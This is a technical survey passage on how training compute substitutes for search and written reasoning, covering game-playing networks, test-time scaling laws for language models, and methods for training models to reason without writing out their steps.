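All the agents trained with a search of 64 nodes, where a node is a position in the search tree. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes at test time. Ten times more training compute cut the test-time compute needed to reach a given strength by a factor of about 15. This trade-off held down to a single-node search, in which the network chooses a move by looking only at the current position.

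Suppose a player needs 512 nodes to reach a certain strength. Jones measured computation rather than nodes, and a larger network uses more computation at each node. If the network's size stays fixed, though, 15 times less computation means 15 times fewer nodes. After $k$ tenfold increases in training compute, the player needs

$$n_k = \max\left(1, \frac{512}{15^k}\right)$$

nodes to play as well as before.

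| Training compute | Nodes needed per move |
|---|---|
| Original amount | 512 |
| 10 times as much | about 34 |
| 100 times as much | about 2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 (the floor) |

At the last step, the division gives 0.15 nodes, but the program has to run its network at least once per move. It would reach this minimum with about 200 times the original training. Further training could make the program stronger but couldn't reduce the compute needed for each move.

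A real network of fixed size might stop improving before then. Performance in each of Jones's training runs eventually levelled off, at a point that depended partly on the network's size, so making the most of a larger training budget often required a larger network. Some of the computation that replaced search therefore went into adding layers and neurons rather than training the same network for longer.

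The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected test-time compute to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

The compute needed for training also rises steeply with the difficulty of the game. In Jones's fitted curves, the minimum compute for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column, so going from 6×6 to 9×9 took about 343 times as much. A network that no longer needs search on a small board may need it on a slightly larger one, unless its training compute grows at the same rate.

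### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to play chess without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move.

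To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the one with the best predicted chances. This isn't quite a one-pass answer, but the runs don't depend on each other, so the program needs no more sequential steps than a single pass. The team also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's top move in one pass. These solved 66 percent of test puzzles, compared with 83 percent for networks of the same size that rated each move separately. Much of that difference seems to come from having fewer training examples, because each position supplies only one best move but many move ratings.

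The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess in blitz games (a few minutes per player). Ruoss and his co-authors describe this as grandmaster level. The network also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so it could not have reached that score by memorising them.

The same network had a lower rating, 2299, against other programs on Lichess. This may be because humans resign lost positions that programs play on, because the two groups of players have ratings that don't match, or because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish in completely winning positions, where it tended to drift between plans. When its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 percent, the program played whichever of them Stockfish chose.

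In a tournament between programs, search still made a large difference:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer and its teacher, Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 |

The gaps range from 412 to 478 points. Even at the smallest gap, the player without search would be expected to score only about 9 percent. Ruoss and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between programs with different training and inputs, but for AlphaZero and Leela the network is the same in both columns. They also found that increasing the network's size helped less as it grew. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, while doubling the size from there added only 40. They leave open whether a still larger network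 would close the gap.

Depth also mattered, as expected from the theory of what a single pass can compute. Among networks with the same number of parameters, one with 2 layers solved 55 percent of puzzles, one with 4 layers solved 41 percent, and one with 16 layers solved 81 percent. Increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) suspected that imitating search was part of the problem. The best move for a player who can search may not be the best for one who can't, and a player without search also reaches different positions. The researchers took a Leela network that had learned from search results and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy had risen from 93.9 to 94.9 percent on 100,000 puzzles and from 77 to 81 percent on problems with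 a forced checkmate in four moves. Its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly.

These gains came from moves that the original network had nearly chosen. It ranked the right move second in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed, and further training recovered none of the solutions it had given less than about a 5 percent probability. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence of their strength against humans comes almost entirely from online blitz, and nobody has tested them in long games.

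### An exchange formula for language models

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. Given a fixed amount of computation, is it better to train a larger model or to let a smaller one think for longer?

They start with two standard approximations. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ tokens takes about $X = 6ND_{\text{pretrain}}$ arithmetic operations. Using it to generate $D_{\text{inference}}$ tokens takes about $Y = 2ND_{\text{inference}}$. Training takes three times as many operations per token because it also requires computing how to change the weights.

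A model with $M$ times as many parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both costs by $M$. Its total is $M(X+Y)$. The smaller model costs only $X$ to train, so it can use the savings to think. If its inference compute grows by a factor $k$, the totals match when

$$X + kY = M(X + Y).$$

Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = M + (M-1)\frac{X}{Y} = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}(M-1).$$

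For a model 14 times larger, this becomes $14 + 39\,D_{\text{pretrain}}/D_{\text{inference}}$. The budget for thinking then depends on how much people use the model:

| Inference tokens compared with pretraining tokens | Factor by which the small model's inference compute can grow |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | about 18 |
| The same number | 53 |
| One tenth as many | 404 |

A company that trains a model and then runs it on relatively few queries can put a large share of the savings into each one. With heavy use, the savings per query become small and the factor approaches 14, because the only remaining gain is that a smaller network takes less compute to run.

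Snell and his co-authors tested this on 500 high-school-level competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a model about 14 times larger. The small model could use its computation to revise its answers or to search among many solutions with the help of a verifier, a second model that scores each step. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. For each level and amount of computation, they chose the method that worked best.

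Extra thinking generally worked better than a larger model on the three easiest difficulty levels, and sometimes on the fourth, especially when the model was to generate few tokens compared with the number used in pretraining. The larger model was often better on the two hardest levels or under heavy use. On the hardest level, extra thinking helped little with any method. Snell and colleagues conclude that pretraining compute and thinking compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

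A rough calculation shows why difficulty matters so much. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem 30 percent of the time, 18 attempts almost always include a right answer. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 18 attempts have less than a 2 percent chance of including one, and 404 have only about a 33 percent chance. The program still has to recognise the right answer. Revision and search can do better than independent attempts, but they also help little when the model almost never gets close.

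The comparison favoured thinking in some ways. It used known answers to sort the problems, and its budget left out the computation for the 2,048 attempts. The larger model produced only one solution to each problem, so the experiment does not show how it would have done with extra thinking. It still wrote that solution out token by token, so where it won, it hadn't necessarily learned to do without written steps.

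### Training a model that will get many attempts

Snell's team compared models that already existed. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they know in advance that it will get many attempts at each question. Their "Train-to-Test" laws choose the number of parameters $N$, training tokens $D$ and attempts $k$ together, subject to separate budgets for training and inference:

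$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

One of the two versions predicts the model's loss, a measure of error, as

$$\widehat{L}(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + \frac{G}{k^\gamma}.$$

Here $E$ is the error that remains no matter how much the parameters, data and attempts increase, and the researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Increasing any of the three reduces the error, with diminishing returns. But under a fixed inference budget, doubling the size of the model halves the number of attempts it can make.

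The standard advice, known as the Chinchilla rule after a DeepMind model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For models that will make repeated attempts at a problem, Roberts and colleagues recommend much smaller models and far more tokens per parameter. They fitted their scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then checked the advice by training 21 models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

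On a test of multi-step arithmetic, the best of these small models had 37 million parameters and got at least one right answer within its inference budget on 57.9 percent of questions. The best model trained along standard lines had 901 million parameters and scored 18.4 percent. The inference budget allowed the small model 27 attempts per question and the large one just one. The small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter, with the same training budget as the large one. Small models scored higher on all eight tasks, though sometimes both scores were very low, such as 0.14 and 0.07 percent on a set of elementary science questions.

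The scoring helps the small models, because a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were simple. Fine-tuning on particular tasks reduced the small models' advantage but did not remove it.

If the result carries over to large models, cheap test-time compute could lead developers away from models that answer well at the first attempt. For a given training budget, the standard rule minimizes loss on a single attempt. The Train-to-Test laws trade some of that quality for repeated samples that each take less compute. They concern repeated samples, not longer chains of thought, but they show that more efficient development need not reduce a model's dependence on thinking.

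### What reasoning training is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how much pretraining it would take to match the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, for example, was probably based on the earlier GPT-4o, with additional training that rewarded useful chains of thought. The question is how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to get the same score as o1.

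Epoch first fitted an S-shaped curve $g$ that relates training compute to benchmark scores within a family of models. If the reasoning model scores $s$ and its predecessor used training compute $C$, the "compute-equivalent gain" is

$$\frac{g^{-1}(s)}{C}.$$

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9. Estimates of the gain across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably increased compute by less than 20 percent.

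That tenfold gain combines the effects of new weights and longer thinking. To separate them, Epoch compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The new weights and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If the tenfold gain were split into two equal factors, each would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by a little over three.

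Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain that remains in that mode may come from reasoning written out in the visible answer rather than reasoning absorbed into the weights. Epoch also had to assume that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

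The size of the gain varied a lot by task. About one in ten of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models were barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken, for instance, but far better at competition mathematics. Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had few models to compare and other improvements in training could distort the curve. A very large gain can also be hypothetical, since there may not be enough text for the equivalent amount of pretraining.

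### Equal scores do not imply the same skill

All these exchange rates compare total scores. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. A small model with plenty of time to think solves 45 of the easy problems and 5 of the hard ones, while a larger model with one attempt solves 35 and 15. Both score 50 percent, so on this test thinking has fully substituted for size. But the larger model solved at least ten hard problems that the smaller one missed, and missed at least ten easy ones that the smaller one solved by thinking, so it hasn't absorbed what the smaller model does in its reasoning.

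Snell's results suggest that this worry applies in practice, because extra thinking and extra parameters helped most at different levels of difficulty. It also applies to Epoch's estimates, since ten times more pretraining might teach a model enough extra facts to match a reasoning model on science questions without making it any better at long calculations.

Game ratings also hide differences of this kind. In a control experiment, Miłosz and his co-authors trained the Leela network on puzzles alone. It made the largest gains in tactics of any version in the study, but its rating fell by about 260 points. Anyone who judged it by puzzles would have concluded that it had absorbed more chess, although it had become a much weaker player.

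An early version of the Hex network that held its own against 10,000 simulations disagreed with the search's choice of move in almost half of positions. Some of those disagreements won't have mattered, because several moves can be equally good. When Anthony and colleagues compared two early versions that predicted the search's moves about equally well, one was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had learned from the full distribution of visits, which showed which mistakes were serious and which were harmless. A network can thus reach its teacher's strength without copying all of its decisions.

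Still, games provide better evidence of absorption than a matching score. Researchers trained these networks directly on the results of search, then tested them without it on positions they had mostly never seen. Miłosz and his co-authors also cite studies that looked inside Leela's networks. One found signs that a network had learned to represent good moves several turns ahead. Another found that the middle layers often identified the winning move in a puzzle, but the last layer selected a safer one. At least some of what search does for a chess program seems to have moved into the weights, though the remaining gap of more than 400 points suggests that a good deal has not.

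### Why games may be an easy case

The rules of chess and Hex are short and fixed, so a program can compute exactly what position follows any move. It can also generate as many new games as its operators can pay for and score each one without error. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64 to update the network. Most questions that people ask language models have no comparable rules for generating practice examples and checking answers.

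Language models often have to rely on another model, a verifier, to judge their solutions instead, and search can find solutions that the verifier wrongly rates highly. When Snell's team searched harder for solutions with high ratings, results on easy problems got worse. Some of the highly rated solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others had shrunk to one or two steps. Training on such solutions would risk putting the verifier's mistakes into the model's weights. The team suggests training the model on the results of its thinking as a next step, but they didn't try it.

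Games are also narrow. Silver and his colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using the same method, whereas a language model has to use one set of weights for law, cookery, programming and everything else. If Jones is right that training takes more compute because it has to work across every case, the exchange rate from Hex could be far too favourable for language. Games can also have a fixed board size. An ordinary chessboard always has 64 squares, so a network never faces the ever longer inputs that, in theory, cause trouble for a fixed number of layers.

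Mathematics and programming come closest to board games because software can check many of the answers. Reasoning training has brought its largest gains in these fields, as Epoch's comparison also suggests. But someone still has to supply problems that cover the skill, whereas a Hex program generates new ones each time it plays against itself.

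## Training a model to leave out its written steps

Chess and Hex networks learned to play well without search because researchers trained them on the results of searches. For language models, the closest equivalent is to start with written reasoning and train the model to reach the same answers with less and less of it. Researchers have mostly tried this on arithmetic and small puzzles.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

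The gradual method comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, which tested it on the multiplication of long numbers. To multiply 12 by 34 on paper, one works out 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then adds them to get 408. The researchers wrote all numbers backwards, units first, to make the digits easier to predict. The question becomes 2 1 × 4 3, the working 8 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer 8 0 4. Training then follows a schedule:

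1. The model learns to write the full working, 8 4 + 0 6 3, and then the answer.
2. The researchers delete the first symbol of the working from every example, and the model trains on 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer.
3. They delete the next symbol, continue training, and repeat this until nothing stands between the question and the answer.

Let $x$ be the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the working and $y$ the answer. With $s$ tokens deleted, training minimises

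$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x),$$

and $s$ rises from 0 to $m$. The model no longer has to write the deleted tokens, but it still has to get everything after them right, so its layers have to make up for whatever the deleted tokens contributed.

In these experiments, the working took 46 tokens for 4-digit numbers and 246 for 9-digit numbers, or about three times the square of the number of digits. The schedule removed eight tokens in each pass through the 808,000 training examples, so removing all the working for 9-digit numbers took about 31 passes.

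GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, multiplied perfectly at every length tested when it wrote out its working. When it trained only on questions and answers, it got 29 percent of the 4-digit problems right and none of those with 7 or 9 digits. After training that gradually removed the written steps, it got 100 percent right with 4 digits, 95 percent with 5 or 7 and 99 percent with 9. On 9-digit problems it was also 11 times as fast as the version that wrote its working. The model still uses more than one forward pass per answer. It writes the 17 or 18 digits of the product of two 9-digit numbers in order, with at least one forward pass for every few digits, and can read the earlier digits as it writes the later ones.

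With 11-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero once all the written steps were removed. A version that still wrote some of the steps got more than 70 percent right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote them all. Deng, Choi and Shieber suggest that much larger models, with up to a hundred layers, could absorb harder tasks, but they didn't test models that large.

Training was also fragile, because each deletion suddenly changes the task. On 7-digit problems, accuracy dropped to zero at one point and recovered only because the researchers took two precautions. After every deletion they reset the optimiser, the algorithm that sets how far each weight moves, and they occasionally deleted a few tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage. When they deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, the model failed to learn the task. Of two 9-digit runs that differed only in their random seed,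 only one solved the task.

The researchers also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems at school level:

| Model | Accuracy with written steps | Trained on answers only | After gradual removal | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
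| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

Mistral's 51 percent was notable in 2024, since the much larger GPT-4 scored 44 percent when it had to answer directly. But Phi-3, the best of the four models at written reasoning, gained only three points from the removal schedule. A model that reasons better in writing evidently doesn't always absorb more, though Phi-3's result is weak evidence of a general pattern because such unstable training could have produced one poor run.

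### Training on the answers alone

A simpler method is to let a model reason, discard the reasoning and train the model on the answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, did this with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. (Psychologists call automatic thinking System 1 and deliberate thinking System 2.) The model first answered each question with a slow method, such as reasoning step by step or rewriting the question before answering it. The researchers kept only answers that stayed the same across repeated attempts or after harmless changes to the question, so they needed no answer key. They then trained the same model to give those answers directly.

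| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Follow a series of coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia despite a misleading opinion in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge which of two replies is better (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
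| Solve GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The clearest success was on the judging task. In the slow method, the model drew up a list of criteria, scored the replies on each one and averaged the scores, which took about 2,100 tokens. After training, it needed four tokens and agreed with people more often. Swapping the order of the replies changed its verdict in 12 percent of cases, down from 57 percent before training. The improvement carried over to a second set of questions not used in training.

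The result for last letters is more ambiguous. When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5 percent, so much of the gain came from practice at the task rather than from the slow method. The final model also correctly answered more than half of the questions that a single run of the slow method would be expected to get wrong. The strict definition of internalization requires a model to reproduce the procedure it learned from, and this model had learned the task without doing so.

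In the coin task, the trained model still wrote 50 tokens on average to answer a yes-or-no question, so it may have worked through some steps in the visible reply.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, training on answers alone did not improve results on word problems. The two experiments used very different data, so comparing this result with the 51 percent Mistral reached exaggerates the advantage of gradual removal. Yu and colleagues trained on 7,461 problems, and only 57 percent of the answers they used as targets were correct. Deng, Choi and Shieber had 378,000 training problems. With that many, training Mistral on answers alone gave 38 percent, and removing the steps gradually added 13 points.

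The kind of reasoning probably matters too. A network can score several criteria or look up the last letters of several words in parallel, but in a word problem each calculation often depends on the result of the one before. Yu and colleagues don't offer a tested explanation and leave open how to tell in advance which tasks the training will work on.

### Which procedures a small network absorbs

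Experiments on ordinary language can't easily separate the difficulty of a procedure from the quality of the data. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore used simulated machines whose every step is known. Most were counters, which keep a running total modulo $n$, like the sums modulo 7 in the example above. Another machine tracked rearrangements of three objects. Networks with four layers had to predict a machine's final state after 15, 20 or 25 steps.

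Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks in three ways. Some networks saw only the inputs and the final state. Others learned to write out every intermediate state. For a third group, the researchers started with all the states and removed them one by one, beginning with the first. They ran each combination of machine, length and training method with 30 different random seeds, and counted a run as a success if the network got more than 95 percent of new lists right. Average accuracy would have been a poor measure because, after gradual removal, a network usually either solved the task or did no better than chance.

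Networks learned the task easily when they wrote out every state, but failed to learn it when trained on final states alone. Gradually removing the written states often produced networks that gave the right final state directly, and this could work even with a single layer. However, in a comparison of counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, it succeeded in only about a third of runs.

The order of deletion mattered a great deal. With the running totals 3, 1, 0, 2, 6 from the earlier example, deleting from the left removes the 3 first, then the 1. Deleting from the right removes the 2 first, then the 0, and keeps the final 6. In the same comparison, deletion from the right failed every time. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* reported a similar result for multiplication and suggested that later steps are harder to absorb because they depend on earlier ones and the network has only a few positions in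 the text in which to compute them. Tsilivis and colleagues think the cause is how their networks track position. Deleting from the right moves the hard part of the calculation to a new place in the text at every stage, while deleting from the left keeps it in the same place. They also tried keeping every second state, then every third and so on, which worked better than deletion from the left in very shallow networks.

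Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether a network absorbs 25 steps by carrying out one step per layer. They compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and roughly equal numbers of parameters, so the shallower networks were wider. The wide, shallow networks succeeded more often, and those with 25 layers did poorly even though they had a layer for every step. This suggests that the networks learned parallel shortcuts of the kind that theory predicts, rather than an internal copy of the written steps. The comparison is flawed because the wider networks also had more attention heads (128 against 86 in the largest size), and in a separate test, adding heads made success more likely even when the width stayed the same. Deep networks may also simply be harder to train.

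This preference for width may not extend to harder procedures. Every machine in the study allows a shortcut of fixed depth, including the one that rearranges three objects. Rearranging five objects probably has no such shortcut, and in experiments by He and colleagues on that task, networks with more layers could follow longer lists.

### Counters of prime order

Surprisingly, counting modulo 11 or 13 was harder to absorb than counting modulo 14, 15 or 16, even though the larger counters have more states. Prime values of $n$ were generally the hardest. Making the layers wider helped, but less with primes than with other numbers.

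Tsilivis and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. To add modulo 15, a network can add modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and then combine the results. Take 7 + 11. Modulo 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 0. Modulo 5 they leave 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The only number below 15 that leaves 0 after division by 3 and 3 after division by 5 is 3, and that is indeed 18 modulo 15. For

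$$n = p_1^{v_1} p_2^{v_2} \cdots p_k^{v_k},$$

where the $p_j$ are different primes, the researchers prove that a transformer can follow the counter for $T$ steps with about $\log T$ layers, whose width grows in proportion to

$$p_1^{v_1} + p_2^{v_2} + \cdots + p_k^{v_k}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this gives a width of 3 + 5 = 8 for counting modulo 15, but 13 for counting modulo 13, because 13 is prime and can't be split up. The researchers conjecture that smaller solutions are easier to find in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because networks absorbed the counter modulo 16 more easily than the one modulo 13, even though the formula gives it a width of 16, since $16 = 2^4$ is a power of a single prime.

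### Accuracy on unusual inputs

Networks that had absorbed a counter often failed when the inputs came from a different distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the networks on lists where every number from 0 to $n-1$ was equally likely, then tested them on lists where large numbers were more common. For a list of 25 numbers from 0 to 6, this change raises the average total from 75 to 120. Networks that wrote out their states did almost as well as before. Networks that no longer wrote their steps were much less likely to reach 95 percent on the new lists, even if they had reached it on ordinary ones.

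In two runs that the researchers plotted in detail, for counters modulo 3 and 4, accuracy on the skewed lists fell gradually as they removed more of the written states. Extra layers helped with counting modulo 2, but not modulo 3 or 5. The researchers hypothesize that without written steps, a shallow network has to reduce the sum of many numbers at once, and that it learns to do this only from typical lists. This resembles the shortcut described earlier.

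*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin and colleagues) found a similar weakness without removing any steps. The researchers trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch to answer small chains of equations directly, such as

$$a = 6+2, \quad b = a-3, \quad c = 4+b,$$

where the model has to find $c$ modulo 23. If the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve all problems with up to five steps. It then got 99 percent right with six steps and nearly 90 percent with seven, although it had never trained on problems that long.

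To see how it did this, Lin and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a slightly different problem and measured the effect on the answer. The model appeared to work out each result at the end of its equation and pass it to the next equation in deeper layers. When the researchers stopped it from attending to anything before the current equation, it could no longer solve the problems. So a network can carry out a series of steps internally, at least when the series is short and always has the same layout.

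Shuffling the equations in the training data lowered the model's accuracy on five-step problems to about 40 percent. It got 90 to 92 percent of these problems right when no variable followed a minus sign, but only 2 or 3 percent when four did. In the example above, the model can ignore the letters and compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation were $b = 3-a$, the 6 and the 2 would have to change sign, and the model could no longer just string the numbers together.

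Four large language models from 2024 had the same difficulty with variables after a minus sign when Lin and colleagues told them to answer without written steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent as the number of these variables rose from none to two. It did better on nine-step problems with none than on three-step problems with two. Counting the steps a model can do without writing them down can therefore be misleading, since nine easy steps may need less real reasoning than three awkward ones.

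The two studies tested different kinds of unusual problems. Lin and colleagues used longer problems, which their fixed-order model handled well. Tsilivis and colleagues kept the length the same and changed the numbers. A network may do well on one kind and fail on the other.

The studies also disagree about whether direct training can work. Lin's model learned to solve five-step problems from answers alone, while the networks of Tsilivis and colleagues failed with 15 or more steps. The difference in length may explain this, but so may the training data. Lin's model also saw problems with one to four steps, which could have served as a course from easy to hard. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite other work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps by training on a mix of short and long multiplications.

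### A proof that removal can teach parity

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that gradual removal can work perfectly on the puzzle of hidden bits, in which direct training gets stuck. Here each of the $d$ input bits is 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the $k$ hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Their network has a single layer with simplified attention, and it computes its answer from the input bits $x_1,\dots,x_d$ as

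$$\sigma\left(\sum_j W_j x_j\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ gives 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. Training therefore only has to find which weights $W_j$ should be nonzero.

Suppose the hidden bits are at positions 2, 5 and 9. The written steps give the parity of $x_2$, then of $x_2$ and $x_5$, then of all three.

1. With all the steps in the training text, the network learns that the first written result depends on position 2, and it sets $W_2$ to −1.
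2. The researchers delete that first result. The network now has to predict the parity of $x_2$ and $x_5$ directly. It already has the right weight for position 2, so its answer is wrong exactly when $x_5$ is 1. This makes position 5 stand out, and training sets $W_5$ to −1.
3. They delete the second result, and training finds position 9 in the same way.

At the end, the network computes $\sigma(-(x_2+x_5+x_9))$ in one forward pass. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the network is right on *every* possible input. Each stage needs a number of examples proportional to $d^3$ times a logarithmic factor, and the total running time is polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. One layer is enough here, whereas the proof by Huang and colleagues needed several.

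The theorem guarantees success on all inputs, but in the researchers' own experiments with counters, the network failed on unusual ones. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute most of this difference to $\sigma$, which they built into the theorem's network and which gives the correct parity for any whole number. In the counter experiments, the network had to learn this part from examples, and they think this caused the failures. If they are right, removing the steps can teach a network which inputs matter, but its arithmetic on those inputs is reliable only within the range it was trained on.

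### Mixing long and short reasoning

Removing the steps on a schedule may not be necessary. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on a random mixture of all the stages, from full written steps to the answer alone. Each example included a token specifying the answer's length. With the same total number of examples, these networks also learned to count. A single network could answer directly or write out every state, depending on the length requested.

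Training on the mixture has an advantage over gradual removal. A network trained this way did better on unusual lists when asked to write out its steps. After gradual removal, the network could no longer fall back on written steps. Both methods also taught a simpler network without attention to compute the parity of 12 hidden bits out of 25, even though a tenth of its training labels were wrong. Direct training failed on this task too.

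### Does ordinary training have the same effect?

A large model's training data can resemble this mixture even if nobody designs a removal schedule. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that natural text contains long explanations of some problems and short answers to others. The resemblance is even closer for hybrid models such as Qwen3, whose built-in thinking switch, described in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), plays much the same role as the length token in the counter experiments.

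But the small networks practiced one skill many times. Each counter network saw 6.4 million lists, all built on the same rule. A large model may see many thousands of different kinds of problem, but few examples of any one kind without written steps. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes earlier findings that models learn to reason without writing only under demanding conditions, such as very long training or many examples of the exact combination of steps required. Training on reasoning traces also teaches a model to write its steps. Unless the training data sometimes leaves those steps out, there is little pressure on the model to learn to work without them.

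Direct evidence from larger models is thin. The most favourable comes from *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026), in which researchers trained models on synthetic reasoning about long documents. They then added only a fraction $\alpha$ of the resulting change to the original weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

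The models reasoned visibly with $\alpha = 0.5$ but not with $\alpha = 0.25$, and the visible reasoning took 12.4 times as many output tokens on average. The researchers could still switch the models into a "reasoning mode" that improved their answers without making them write out their reasoning. They argue that the models had internalized the reasoning "or a computation learned from it". The qualification is warranted, because the models may have learned a better way to find information in documents without absorbing the steps in the traces. Answering questions about a document also doesn't necessarily involve long chains of dependent steps.

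Other evidence suggests that training a model to answer more directly can change its style without giving it new abilities. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 questions with GPT-4o's help and gave each an intuitive and a deliberate answer of about the same length. They then trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters to prefer one or the other. Models trained to prefer intuitive answers wrote less and did better on commonsense questions, while those trained to prefer deliberate answers did better at arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. The training questions concerned everyday judgement, such as booking travel or preparing for an interview, so the models had no opportunity to absorb arithmetic. The results do show that training a model to give shorter answers can weaken skills that benefit from written steps.

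The failures that Lin and colleagues found in large models are harder to interpret now. The models date from 2024, before developers routinely trained on long reasoning traces, and the researchers couldn't check whether the training data included similar equations. Later models might do better, although writing out reasoning in the reply could inflate their scores in non-thinking mode.

Written reasoning could also become shorter without any of it moving into the weights. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces long explanations with a short series of abstract tokens, partly to save time and money. Another approach, Coconut, feeds the network's internal state back in as the next input, so the model never has to choose a word. *SIM-CoT* (2025) builds on this by training each hidden step to match a particular step of written reasoning. These models still take several steps in sequence before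 they answer, but people can no longer read the steps. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that in chess the trained weights matter more than the hidden scratchpad.

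## Combining stored facts without writing them down

The supply of practice problems is unlimited for sums and puzzles but not for questions about the world. A language model stores too many facts for any training set to cover every pair. To answer such questions without writing out their reasoning, later models will have to combine facts in a single forward pass, including facts that no text has combined before.

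### Two-hop questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to combine the separately stored facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. This makes it a two-hop question, and Lennon, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity. A model that reasons in writing can write "John Lennon" first and then only has to look up his spouse. To answer in one pass, a model has to identify Lennon and look up his spouse before it runs out of layers.

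Two-hop questions test absorption well because researchers can check each fact separately. If a model correctly completes "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but fails on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has stored both facts but failed to combine them. Theoretical limits on depth do not explain the failure, because the question needs only two dependent steps and the models in these studies have dozens of layers.

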